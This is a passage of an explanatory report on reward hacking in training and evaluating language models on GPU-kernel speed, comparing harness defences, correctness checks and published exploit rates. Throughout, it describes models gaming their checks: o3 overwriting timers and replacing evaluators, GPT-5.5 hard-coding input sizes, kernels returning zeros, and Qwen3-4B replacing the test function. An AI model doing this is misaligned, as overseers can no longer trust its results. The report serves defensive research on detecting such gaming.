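Repeating a measurement reduces random noise, but it can't remove an error that affects every run in the same direction. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) measured how much a compiler's optimizations speed up ordinary C programs. The measured speedup could depend on details that should be irrelevant, such as the total size of the environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to every program) or the order in which the linker combined the program's files. These details change where data sits in memory, which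 affects how fast the processor can reach it.

The resulting bias was sometimes large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether an optimization helped. It appeared on every processor and with both compilers they tried. They also surveyed 133 recent papers from leading conferences and judged that none of those with experimental results had adequately addressed it. One of their remedies is to repeat the experiment in many randomly varied setups, which is more demanding than running one setup many times. CUDA-L1's random ordering applies this idea to one source of bias.

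Nobody in those experiments was trying to get a false result. Training on speed adds pressure toward false results because it reinforces any program that happens to suit the harness's setup. A kernel that runs faster only because of where this harness places its data in memory would earn the same reward as one that would be faster anywhere.

### Repeating the measurement and checking what ran

Timing a program on a second GPU works well against accidental timing errors, but an exploit that hides its work in an extra stream will hide it on the second GPU too. The two readings will then agree, which could make the false result look more reliable. The recheck also runs only for large speedups, so a false 2x speedup may never trigger it.

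Li and colleagues rely on the second model mentioned earlier to catch exploits that repetition can't expose. It reads the code alongside the three most similar known exploits. That should help with variations on known exploits, but the database has nothing similar to a new kind.

Another defence is to check which kernels the GPU ran, as Liu and colleagues did when training Dr. Kernel. PyTorch models have one mode for training and another for use, and in one example the program skipped the real computation whenever the model was in its default mode. Their harness therefore runs each program in both modes and checks whether a Triton kernel ran in either.

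In the runs described earlier, training without this check soon stalled. Liu and colleagues evaluated both versions with the check, so the version trained without it got no credit for skipped kernels. When the 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the check, only 1.7% of its programs for single operations were exploits, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, whose reward tested only for Triton code in the program's text.

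If those rates come from the same check, they leave out any exploit that runs a kernel. The check requires only that some Triton kernel runs, whether or not it does anything useful. The summation kernel that took up 0.014% of GPU time would pass, and so would a program that runs a token kernel and hides the rest of its work. Gao and colleagues apply a similar rule on Huawei's chips, where a correct program gets no speed reward unless the harness can attribute the run to the program's own kernel.

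### Moving the clock out of reach

A harness can also run the candidate and the reference in separate processes. The candidate then can't replace the harness's timer or find the reference program in its own memory. SOL-ExecBench and CANN Bench both start a new process for each program, mainly to keep one program from affecting the next. A candidate can still tamper with any timer that runs inside its own process, so SOL-ExecBench also compares the memory addresses of the critical timing functions before and after each run.

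Zhong and colleagues tested the limits of such defences with a loop in which an attacker agent looks for an exploit, a repairer agent changes the harness to block it, and a solver confirms that honest work still passes. They ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and repairer. The attacker could read the harness's code, and a repair found on one task could spread to the others. The final harness ran the reference and the candidate in separate processes, protected Python's basic functions, waited for all streams to finish and rejected placeholders.

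They then tested it on one matrix-multiplication task with programs from two stronger models. The programs included attacks based on a description of a known exploit, attacks the models devised themselves, and honest attempts. An attack counted as successful if it passed the correctness check with a speedup of at least 12, while the threshold for an honest attempt was a speedup of 0.5.

| Programs | Original harness | After the loop | After a further repair |
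|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, known exploits | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, own attacks | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest attempts | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, known exploits | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own attacks | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, honest attempts | 90% | 0% | 92% |

The loop's final harness blocked every attack, but it also blocked every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had used the reference program as the solver on these tasks. That program never used the standard method for loading a custom CUDA kernel, so the repairing agent disabled the method without noticing. Another defence ran each timed pass in a new thread, which broke honest programs that managed their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library. One further repair, guided by an honest program that the harness had wrongly rejected, relaxed both defences without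 letting the attacks back in.

The zeros in the table are less conclusive than they look. With a threshold of 12, a program with a false speedup of 5 counts as a failed attack, although it would earn a large reward in training. The stronger models also wrote their attacks once, without feedback, and the researchers scored the same programs against each version of the harness. But a model in training gets a reward after every attempt and can adapt to the defences. The attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended, and a short test can miss some of them. Attackers that couldn't read the harness never found the attack that slowed the reference in 49 attempts on that task, but attackers that could read the harness used this attack twice.

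The results don't show that timing is always harder to defend than tests. Zhong and colleagues also applied the loop to 77 command-line tasks with pass/fail scoring. Afterward, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%, and the known exploits worked 39% of the time, down from 50%. The success rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. One likely reason these tasks were harder to defend is that KernelBench's tasks all share one harness, so a single repair protects them all, whereas each command-line task needs its own tests. In a separate audit of 1,968 command-line tasks, frontier models found an exploit in 323 (16%) without seeing the test code.

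Defences can also exclude legitimate techniques. SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams because they make it too easy to hide work, even though they can also make a program faster. Lin and colleagues accept this because most of the large kernels in their benchmark gain little from extra streams, but a candidate may be unable to use a technique that its baseline uses. CANN Bench restricts programs that use extra streams because Gao and colleagues don't trust the current software to report every stream to the harness. Some programs also hide their contents by loading machine code that the model compiled in advance, and CANN Bench leaves those to human reviewers.

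A more radical option is to time a complete system instead of one kernel. For *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from real code changes to widely used AI frameworks. They insert the kernel being tested into the framework, run a language model with it, and measure how long the system takes to produce the first token of an answer and each later token. They argue that a speedup measured this way is hard to fake because a faster system is a real gain. Work that a timer on the kernel alone would miss still delays the answer.

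Their results also show how little a score for an isolated kernel can reveal. On average, the models' kernels passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks. That share fell to 19% when the kernels also had to keep the language model's accuracy and come within 2% of the human-written kernel's speed on both measures.

The drawback is a much weaker signal. The readings varied by about 1% between runs, which is enough to hide an improvement in a kernel that takes up little of the system's runtime. Training would also take much more compute, because the whole framework would have to run for every candidate. The measurement still depends on the machine, the workload and the version of the framework, even if the candidate has fewer ways to interfere with it.

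### Scoring speed without a clock

One way to avoid the variation of a real clock is to score a program by the number of instructions it executes, which is much more repeatable than its runtime. But instructions take very different amounts of time. On the matrix task, the plain and tiled kernels carry out the same 8.6 billion multiplications. The tiled kernel is faster because it fetches less data from slow memory, and a count of arithmetic instructions wouldn't reflect that advantage at all. A model trained to reduce the count might even remove the extra instructions that make tiling work.

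Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, studied more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs in which a programmer had made a competition entry faster. The programs' running times on ordinary computers varied so much that some edits appeared to be improvements when they weren't, so the researchers ran them in gem5 instead. This widely used simulator imitates a processor and its memory step by step and calculates how long each program would take. The same program with the same input then gets the same score every time, and the program can't easily change the clock, which runs outside the simulated machine.

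A simulated runtime depends on the simulator as well as the program. If the simulator underestimates how long some operation takes, training will favour programs that use that operation heavily, and they may be slow on a real chip. Detailed simulation is also far slower than running the program, which limits how many candidates a trainer can score. A simulator doesn't guarantee a fair baseline or a correct output either. Nor does it remove the bias that Mytkowicz and colleagues described, which they also found on a processor simulated in a predecessor of gem5.

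## Why correctness checks weaken when speed is rewarded

Pass/fail and speed rewards can use the same correctness check, but under a speed reward the check determines only whether a program gets any reward, and the program's runtime determines how much.

Under a pass/fail reward, a program that skips part of the computation earns no more than one that does all of it, so skipping only helps a model that can't pass otherwise. Under a speed reward, skipping an operation raises the reward whenever it shortens the runtime and the program still passes. Training therefore favors programs that do the least work needed to pass. This is a problem because real checks accept some incorrect programs, and an incorrect program can be faster than any correct one.

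### A term too small to fail the check

Suppose a task adds a correction of at most 0.0005 to a main result, and the check accepts any output within 0.001 of the reference output. The reference implementation takes 1.2 milliseconds. A kernel that computes both spends 0.75 milliseconds on the main result and 0.25 on the correction, for a speedup of 1.2. A kernel that leaves out the correction still passes on every input, and its speedup is 1.6.

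The table puts one such shortened kernel into the familiar group of 16, scored with Kevin's formula.

| Programs | Pass/fail reward | Pass/fail advantage | Speed reward | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 7 complete kernels | 1 | +1.00 | 1.5 | +0.93 |
| 1 shortened kernel | 1 | +1.00 | 1.9 | +1.44 |

Training for speed reinforces the shortened kernel about one and a half times as strongly as a complete one. The remedies from the earlier sections don't help. A cap of 3 doesn't affect a speedup of 1.6, and a second GPU will give a similar reading because the kernel really is that fast. Lowered precision, the most common exploit on SOL-ExecBench, works the same way.

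### The faults that five inputs miss

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong programs KernelBench's correctness check accepts. They took correct CUDA programs for 188 KernelBench tasks and used fixed rules to introduce 10,303 small faults. They kept the 7,384 for which they found a valid input that exposed the error. The official check, which uses five sets of random inputs, missed 16.9% of these.

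| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus changed to minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Merged operations in the wrong order | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Check at the edge of an array deleted | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Threads no longer wait for one another | 27.8% |
| Precision | Running totals kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

Deleting an edge check, letting threads run without waiting for each other, or keeping totals in 16 bits often saves time, while changing a plus to a minus doesn't. The correctness check misses these time-saving faults most often. Du and colleagues introduced faults without regard to speed, so the 16.9% figure isn't an estimate of how often a trained model's kernels are wrong. Rewarding speed in training could push a model toward the faults in the last three rows.

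Testing on more inputs helps catch rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of random inputs, a test with five inputs misses it 95% of the time, while a test with 1,000 misses it about once in 23,000 tries. Li and colleagues found five inputs insufficient for testing CUDA-L1's programs, so they used 1,000.

But drawing more random inputs can't reveal a fault that no input from the same distribution would trigger. The standard inputs for many KernelBench tasks are random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has no effect on those inputs. A kernel that omits it will pass no matter how many inputs are drawn.

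*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that exploited the fixed input size in a task consisting only of a ReLU. The kernel checked whether the input was 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the benchmark. If it was, the kernel returned the input unchanged. Otherwise, it computed the ReLU. The harness measured a 374-fold speedup. Testing on arrays of other sizes wouldn't have exposed the trick, because the kernel computed the ReLU for those.

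That fallback was a working ReLU kernel the model had already written, and it would have earned full marks under a pass/fail reward. The shortcut's only advantage was its speed, so it was useful only because speed was rewarded.

### Tolerances wider than the answer

Most of these checks accept an output if its distance from the reference's is at most

$$a + r \cdot |\text{reference output}|$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $r$ a relative one. Du and colleagues give KernelBench's official value as 0.01 for both, while Zhang and colleagues give its default as 0.0001. They may be describing different versions of the benchmark.

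An absolute tolerance is too loose when the correct outputs are tiny. Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. One KernelBench task applies it to lists of 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. Du and colleagues point out that with a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns all zeros passes every official trial.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a similar gap that let through a kernel with a measured speedup of 104.89x. Wafer's agent wrote the kernel during a KernelBench run on an AMD GPU. The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random values to zero) and a softmax over 16,384 numbers. It requested 256 bytes more fast on-chip memory than the hardware has, but AMD's software launched it anyway. Two of its working arrays then contained whatever happened to be in memory, so the output was garbage. The output still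 passed because the check allowed an error of 0.001, while correct values would have been around 0.00006.

The team became suspicious only because the speedup looked too good. The kernel passed the team's existing checks a second time. The fault looks like an accidental bug, but a speed reward would have counted it as a hundredfold improvement.

Relative tolerances leave room for shortcuts too, as a constructed example on the matrix task shows. Suppose both input matrices hold random numbers between 0 and 1. Each product then averages 1/4, so every output is close to 131,072 / 4 = 32,768, and a relative tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of about 328. A kernel could add up each row of A and each column of B, then estimate each output as

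$$\frac{\text{row sum} \times \text{column sum}}{131{,}072}$$

The typical error of this estimate is $\sqrt{131{,}072}/12 \approx 30$, so all 65,536 outputs would pass comfortably. The kernel would replace 8.6 billion multiplications with 67 million additions. On an H100 it would take about 80 microseconds, the time needed to fetch the inputs, while a kernel that performs all the multiplications in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic takes at least 260 microseconds.

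Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 would stop this trick, because about a quarter of the outputs would then be out of range. But a tolerance can be too tight for legitimate kernels, which round differently from the reference. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup on the solved tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the stricter check mostly removed tasks with long sums, where GPT-5.5's kernels were slow.

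### Answers that hardly change

Some tasks have outputs that barely depend on the particular input. The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, give or take about 0.0003. A kernel could compute the mean once, return the stored value for every later input, and still stay within a tolerance of 0.001.

CUDA-L1 learned a version of this trick during training. Its programs stored each result under the input's memory address and returned it whenever a new input appeared at the same address. Li and colleagues write that this shouldn't pass a correctness check, since the new input requires a different answer, but that in a few cases the old answer was close enough to pass.

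Zhang and colleagues found a kernel, written by Kimi K2.6, that multiplied a large table of predictions by the wrong targets, using the row number where it should have used the column number. The task returns only the average over about a billion entries, and with random data that average is almost the same either way. The kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3.

Three other KernelBench tasks have an output of exactly zero for every possible input. One takes the maximum of each row, leaving a single number, and then subtracts that number's mean, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 wrote programs that return zeros for all three tasks and got speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. No correctness check can reject these programs, because zero is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues blame the task specifications and leave the three tasks out of their results.

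### Correct output without a new kernel

A comparison of outputs also can't show whether the model's own kernel produced them. All six types of exploit in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* take advantage of this:

| Exploit | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the original PyTorch operation |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the result, then copies it with a custom kernel |
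| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never calls it |

The reward in that project is 0 for an incorrect program. For a correct one with speedup $s$ over `torch.compile`, it is

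$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}$$

A program that matches the speed of `torch.compile` by leaving the work to PyTorch earns a reward of 0.55, while a kernel that does the work itself at half that speed earns 0.43. Before this training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel in one attempt on only 43.7% of tasks, so relying on PyTorch was also the safer way to get any reward.

These six exploits are weaker evidence against speed rewards than the ReLU shortcut, because their main benefit is passing the gate, which a pass/fail reward would also encourage. The identity, no-op and unused-output versions even add work, which a speed reward discourages.

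The project used two defences. The first was a static check that followed every name from the program's entry point and required that it reach at least one custom kernel. This caught programs that never referred to their custom kernels, but it still counted a kernel as reachable if it was in a branch that never ran. The project therefore also used GPT-5 as a judge to read each program, with a list of known exploits and a category for unknown ones.

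Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, similarly set the reward to zero when they detect a major exploit. They also score each kernel with a rubric, based partly on how much of the original program the kernel replaces. They added these measures because rewards based on correctness and speedup had led to copied PyTorch code, hard-coded outputs and kernels that replaced only a trivial operation.

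### What remains of the claimed speedups

Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated KernelBench results with a stricter check and a fairer baseline. Seven models each wrote five programs per task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. This selects for speed even without training.

The new baseline lets PyTorch use TF32 for matrix multiplication. The original baseline left it off, so a kernel could appear fast just by calling Nvidia's library with TF32 on. The new check runs each kernel on four versions of the standard inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with the signs reversed. A kernel that fails on any of them counts as incorrect.

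With both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup over PyTorch on the tasks it solved fell from 1.43 to 0.88. That was still the highest of the seven models' averages, the lowest of which was 0.47. So every model's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, although GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks.

Much of that drop came from the switch to a TF32 baseline. On short sequences of operations, the switch alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs had a larger effect, lowering the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline switch lowered it to 0.90.

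Of the 250 tasks, the hidden inputs exposed at least one model's kernel on 14%, and the new baseline cut some model's speedup by at least half on 23.6%. About 65% of tasks were affected by neither change. The first two figures overstate the effect on a single model, because they count a task if any of the seven models was affected.

One of GPT-5.5's kernels failed the hidden inputs because of a numerical mistake rather than cheating. It computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which saves a pass over the data but loses accuracy when the two numbers are close. It passed on the standard inputs and was off by as much as 0.236 when those inputs were tripled. Programmers make this mistake too, and a speed reward favours it because the accurate method takes longer.

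After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the originally claimed speedups this represents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the code of all 453. Both models accepted 405 and both flagged six. The researchers checked those six by hand and classed two as legitimate and four as exploits, including the kernel with the wrong targets.

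The count of four could be too high or too low. One of the four computes running products and stops once the product reaches zero, which gives the right answer for all finite inputs. But eight kernels flagged only by Claude Sonnet 4.6 used incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance. So probably more than four of the surviving kernels are wrong, though still a small share of 453.

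The researchers removed the four exploits by asking for new kernels without showing the model the test inputs or their exact sizes. This works when the model learns about the test from its prompt. It may work less well in training, where the reward reinforces any shortcut that passes, even if the model has never seen the inputs.

### Making the gate harder to pass

On a larger pool of 8,215 faults, Du and colleagues found that the KernelBench-Verified check caught 8.5 percentage points more than the official one. The hidden inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5. All four versions of the inputs have the same size, so they can't expose faults that appear only at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate way to make it fast.

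Harsher test inputs can cause correct kernels to fail. When numbers of mixed sign nearly cancel, the rounding error can be large compared with the result, so two correct kernels can disagree by more than the tolerance. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that tests kernels on numbers of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Choosing inputs to suit each task worked better. With two inputs per task, they caught 94.8% of the faults they had held out when choosing the inputs.

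Wafer responded by running each kernel several times on the same input and requiring bit-identical outputs. This catches a kernel that reads leftover memory, because that memory's contents change between runs, but it wouldn't catch a kernel that always returns zeros. *AutoKernel* (2026) combines such a test with 8 to 10 input sizes, three number formats and inputs chosen to cause numerical trouble, and it measures speed only after a kernel has passed every check.

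*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon, used such checks in a large search. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote kernels for SOL-ExecBench's 235 problems. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the search used the same kind of reward as training does. It scored a kernel by its average speedup if the kernel was correct on every official input size, and discarded it otherwise.

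Each time the search found a new fastest kernel, an automatic check ran it on sizes outside the official set and on extreme values. Large gains also triggered a check for memory errors. Before submitting a kernel to the public leaderboard, the team ran a longer list of checks, including repeating the robustness test with 16 random seeds, looking for known exploits and reviewing the code.

On one problem, the fastest early kernel had a speedup of 5.73 and passed the official test. It used 16-bit multiplications whose rounding error grew with the length of the sums, and it failed on some of the extra sizes. Repairing it lowered the speedup to 4.17, but later versions built on the repaired kernel reached 15.20. In another case, a kernel with a speedup of 1.62 overflowed on extreme values, and the team accepted a replacement that ran at about half the baseline's speed.

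On a third problem, the code review also rejected a kernel that fell back on a standard library, even though the kernel had passed every automatic check. The final version for that problem runs at 0.30 times the baseline's speed.

The extra tests were practical because the system ran them on only 2.6% of candidates, which included 94.9% of the new fastest kernels. This suits a search that keeps the best program. But training reinforces every kernel with a positive advantage, so a trainer who tested only the fastest would still reinforce shortcuts in the others.

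The checks can also be wrong. For a time, CompoundingKernel's scorer accepted evaluations that had skipped some of the official input sizes. When Qu and colleagues found the error, they demoted the affected kernels, which lowered the best speedup on some problems.

### What a proof would add

Tests can show only how a program behaves on the inputs they try. If a kernel passes $n$ independent random tests, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

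$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a kernel passes every test, the 95% upper bound on the share of inputs it gets wrong is 45% for five tests, 17% for 16 and 0.3% for 1,000. The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover negative numbers if all the tests used positive ones. It also assumes a single kernel, whereas training tries thousands. A kernel that is wrong on 30% of inputs will pass five tests about one time in six, and when it passes, the speed reward will favour it if its fault makes it faster.

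*KernelOPT* (2026) acknowledges that its checks are "finite tests, not equivalence proofs", and Qu and colleagues write that their kernels' correctness is tested but not proved. Those kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to review as fast as the agents write them.

A proof of equivalence would cover every input. No general procedure exists for producing one, but proofs are possible for particular kernels. *RESOLVE* (2026) applies a combination of testing and formal proof to kernels that include 31 of KernelBench's single-operation kernels. Formal tools are further behind for the newest hardware. Qu and colleagues found no formal tool that could model the asynchronous matrix operations of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the best candidate covered about 16% of their problems.

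A narrower kind of proof is already practical in some settings. *KernelArmor* (2026) proves that a kernel is free of memory errors and conflicts between threads, given stated assumptions about how it is called. Adding this requirement to an automated optimization loop preserved 99% of the average speedup. But a kernel that only returns zeros can also meet this requirement, so kernels still need to be compared with the reference.

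Even a full proof depends on how equivalence is defined. If outputs had to match bit for bit, many honest kernels would fail because of rounding. If the proof treated numbers as exact, a harmless change in the order of a sum would pass, but so would lowered precision. Proving that the error never exceeds 0.001 would limit the loss of precision, but the kernel that leaves out a correction of at most 0.0005 would still pass. Ruling out both that kernel and the low-precision ones would require proving that the formula is the same and that the rounding error is small.

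Such a proof would stop training from producing faster programs that compute the wrong thing. It wouldn't stop the six exploits that leave the work to PyTorch, because their outputs are correct, and it wouldn't show whether the measured runtime is real.

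## Whether speed scoring produces more cheating than pass/fail scoring

The four differences between the rewards predict that models will exploit speed scores more often than pass/fail scores. Published exploit rates only partly fit that prediction, and most come from evaluations, where a finished model tries to achieve a stated score but isn't trained on the result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* treats cheating in an evaluation as evidence that the model learned to cheat earlier, when it was trained on presumably similar tasks. These rates therefore show which tasks prompt models to cheat, but are weaker evidence of which reward taught them to.

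### o3 on timed and untimed tasks

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published figures on reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in two collections of tasks. RE-Bench contains a few long AI research problems with graded scores. HCAST is a large set of software tasks with a maximum score of 1, many of which have only two possible outcomes. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%), so the rate was about 40 times as high on RE-Bench.

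All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks:

| Task | Score | Runs with reward hacking | What o3 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training script | Runtime | 21 of 21 | Computed the answer in advance and stored it |
| Write a fast GPU kernel | Runtime | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the timer or copied the harness's answer |
| Build a system that solves programming problems | Problems solved | 12 of 28 | Replaced the evaluator or looked for leaked solutions |
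| Other RE-Bench tasks | Other measures | 0 of 55 | |

The cheating rate is 60% (27 of 45 runs) on the two timed tasks combined, against 43% on the untimed programming task. Even if every run were an independent sample, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The rate is also 100% on one timed task but only 25% on the other, which is below the rate on the untimed task. So the comparison includes only two timed tasks and one untimed task, and their rates don't differ consistently by type of score.

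Some of the 12 untimed cases may not be exploits in the sense used here. o3 often wrote code to read stored answers to the programming problems, but no answers were stored. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the code couldn't have earned any reward. In other runs, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success, which works equally well whether or not the task is timed.

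In one of the kernel runs, the program cheated on both the correctness check and the timing. It searched the running code for the reference answer, which the harness had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. Under a pass/fail reward, returning the reference answer would have been enough.

METR doesn't attribute the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST to timing. It suggests that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the two collections with different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The 55 RE-Bench runs with no reported cheating are some evidence that visible scoring code isn't enough to cause it, but METR looked less closely at those runs.

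METR also used different methods to detect cheating on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it looked for abnormally high scores, then read every run on the three tasks where high scores had come from cheating. On HCAST, it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five cases, of which the model-based review flagged four and the high-score check flagged three.

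Five cases are too few for a reliable error rate. But if HCAST's true rate were 30%, the same as RE-Bench's, Claude would have missed more than 300 cases and found only eight. Different detection methods therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap.

Although the HCAST average is low, the cases were concentrated in a few tasks. Six of the eight came from 18 runs on tasks about hiding information in a list of numbers, and the other two came from six runs on a file-recovery task. The rate on those tasks was one in three, about the same as on RE-Bench, and METR reports no cases in the other 1,063 runs. The average for a collection of tasks depends heavily on how many of them have a loophole that the model can find.

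On the training-script task, METR also tested whether clearer instructions would help. It ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be noise, but a misunderstanding of the task can't easily explain rates that stay this high despite clearer instructions.

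### A pass mark for speed

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark that measures speed but scores each patch as pass or fail. A model must make a real codebase faster, and its patch passes if the program stays correct and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. An exploit measured at 100 times the original speed therefore scores the same as an honest patch that just reaches the threshold.

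Shetty and Jain (2025) checked the attempts of recent frontier models with a tool called HackDetector. It prompts GPT-5 several times with the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a list of criteria, and uses the majority answer to decide whether the model's patch is a reward hack. On average, it classed 30% of attempts as reward hacks. Reward hacks that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts on average, and as many as 30% for o3.

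These rates suggest that measuring runtime encourages cheating even when the score is capped. The models stored results between calls, tuned their code to the test inputs and deleted features, all of which can make a program look faster. But GSO has no untimed version of its tasks, so the rates could also reflect how hard the tasks are. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had found by hand, but they don't report its error rate.

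They also found that the hack rate falls as the required speedup rises, and concluded that most of the exploits are crude tricks that can't meet a demanding standard. Part of the fall comes from how they define the rate, which is the share of all attempts that are successful hacks. Raising the required speedup can only remove attempts from that count. Honest patches can fail the higher requirement too, so the fall doesn't show that a patch that meets it is more likely to be honest.

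The fall still shows that many exploits on GSO produce only modest false speedups. If every exploit had made the code appear nearly instantaneous, all of them would have cleared any threshold and the rate would have stayed flat. Modest false speedups would rarely cause the extreme outliers that distort a GRPO update, but they could earn a higher score than an honest patch under an uncapped speed reward.

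### Cheating on tests

AutoTriton is the closest to a pass/fail control among kernel models, because its reward did not depend on speed. When Liu and colleagues tested it, about 10% of its programs for single operations were still exploits. Some defined a Triton kernel but never called it, which satisfied the reward's check for Triton code in the program's text.

Dr. Kernel, which was trained on speed with a stricter check, had a cheating rate of only 1.7%, but it also differs from AutoTriton in size and training data. The comparison shows that a model trained on speed with a good check can cheat less than one trained on correctness with a poor check, but not how much cheating a speed reward would have produced with AutoTriton's weaker check.

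A pass/fail reward can also teach a model to cheat when it almost never did before. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The model earned a reward for correct solutions and a small one for formatting. The harness checked each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, which the model could replace by writing its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not that the model could replace it.

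Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four steps at 256 samples per step. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, it cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14% of answers, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. A model trained the same way without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

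How could this happen when a pass/fail reward gives an exploit no lead over an honest solution? The earlier comparison was between two programs that both pass. A model usually has to choose an approach before it knows whether its honest attempt will pass, and replacing the tests works nearly every time. If honest attempts pass with probability $q$, the average rewards of the two approaches are 1 and $q$. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of cheating by

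$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-q}{\beta}\right)$$

| Honest attempts that pass | Gap in average reward | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | about 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 148 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

A speed reward that scores an exploit at 2 and a dependable honest kernel at 1.2 also leaves a gap of 0.8, with the same factor of about 3,000. A pass/fail reward can therefore favour cheating as strongly as a speed reward does on hard problems. The pass/fail gap closes as the model gets better at honest work, but an honest kernel would have to reach a speedup of 2 to close the gap under a speed reward, and an exploit with a larger false speedup would still score higher.

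The timing of cheating in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fits this explanation. Among the models that learned to exploit a test-based reward, cheating began when the true success rate levelled off or fell. For the three models with the highest cheating rates on new LeetCode problems, 10% to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests came from cheating. The explanation also applies to the small model that Baronio and colleagues abandoned because it couldn't write kernels without cheating.

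In evaluations with visible unit tests, agents also cheated more when honest work was unlikely to succeed. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, each agent hard-coded answers or altered the tests in 0.7% to 2.1% of attempts. On the other nine, whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, the rates were 22% to 44%, which is only two to four cases per agent. On some of those nine problems, an honest program had almost no chance of passing.

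The lower rates leave out what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions. One program, for example, used exhaustive search on small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote such solutions for 20.7% of the clear problems. Four-fifths of these failed the visible tests, so a strict pass/fail reward would have given them nothing.

As programs get larger, it also becomes easier for agents to pass visible tests without writing a working program. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues compared agents' pass rates on visible tests with those on hidden tests that combine the same features. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Deliberate exploits like the lookup-table compiler were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but broke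 when used together. A pass/fail reward would score those programs too highly as well, although most people wouldn't call them cheating.

### Newer rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared four families of tasks under the same conditions, using thirteen models. One family was making programs faster. The table gives exploit rates for four of the models.

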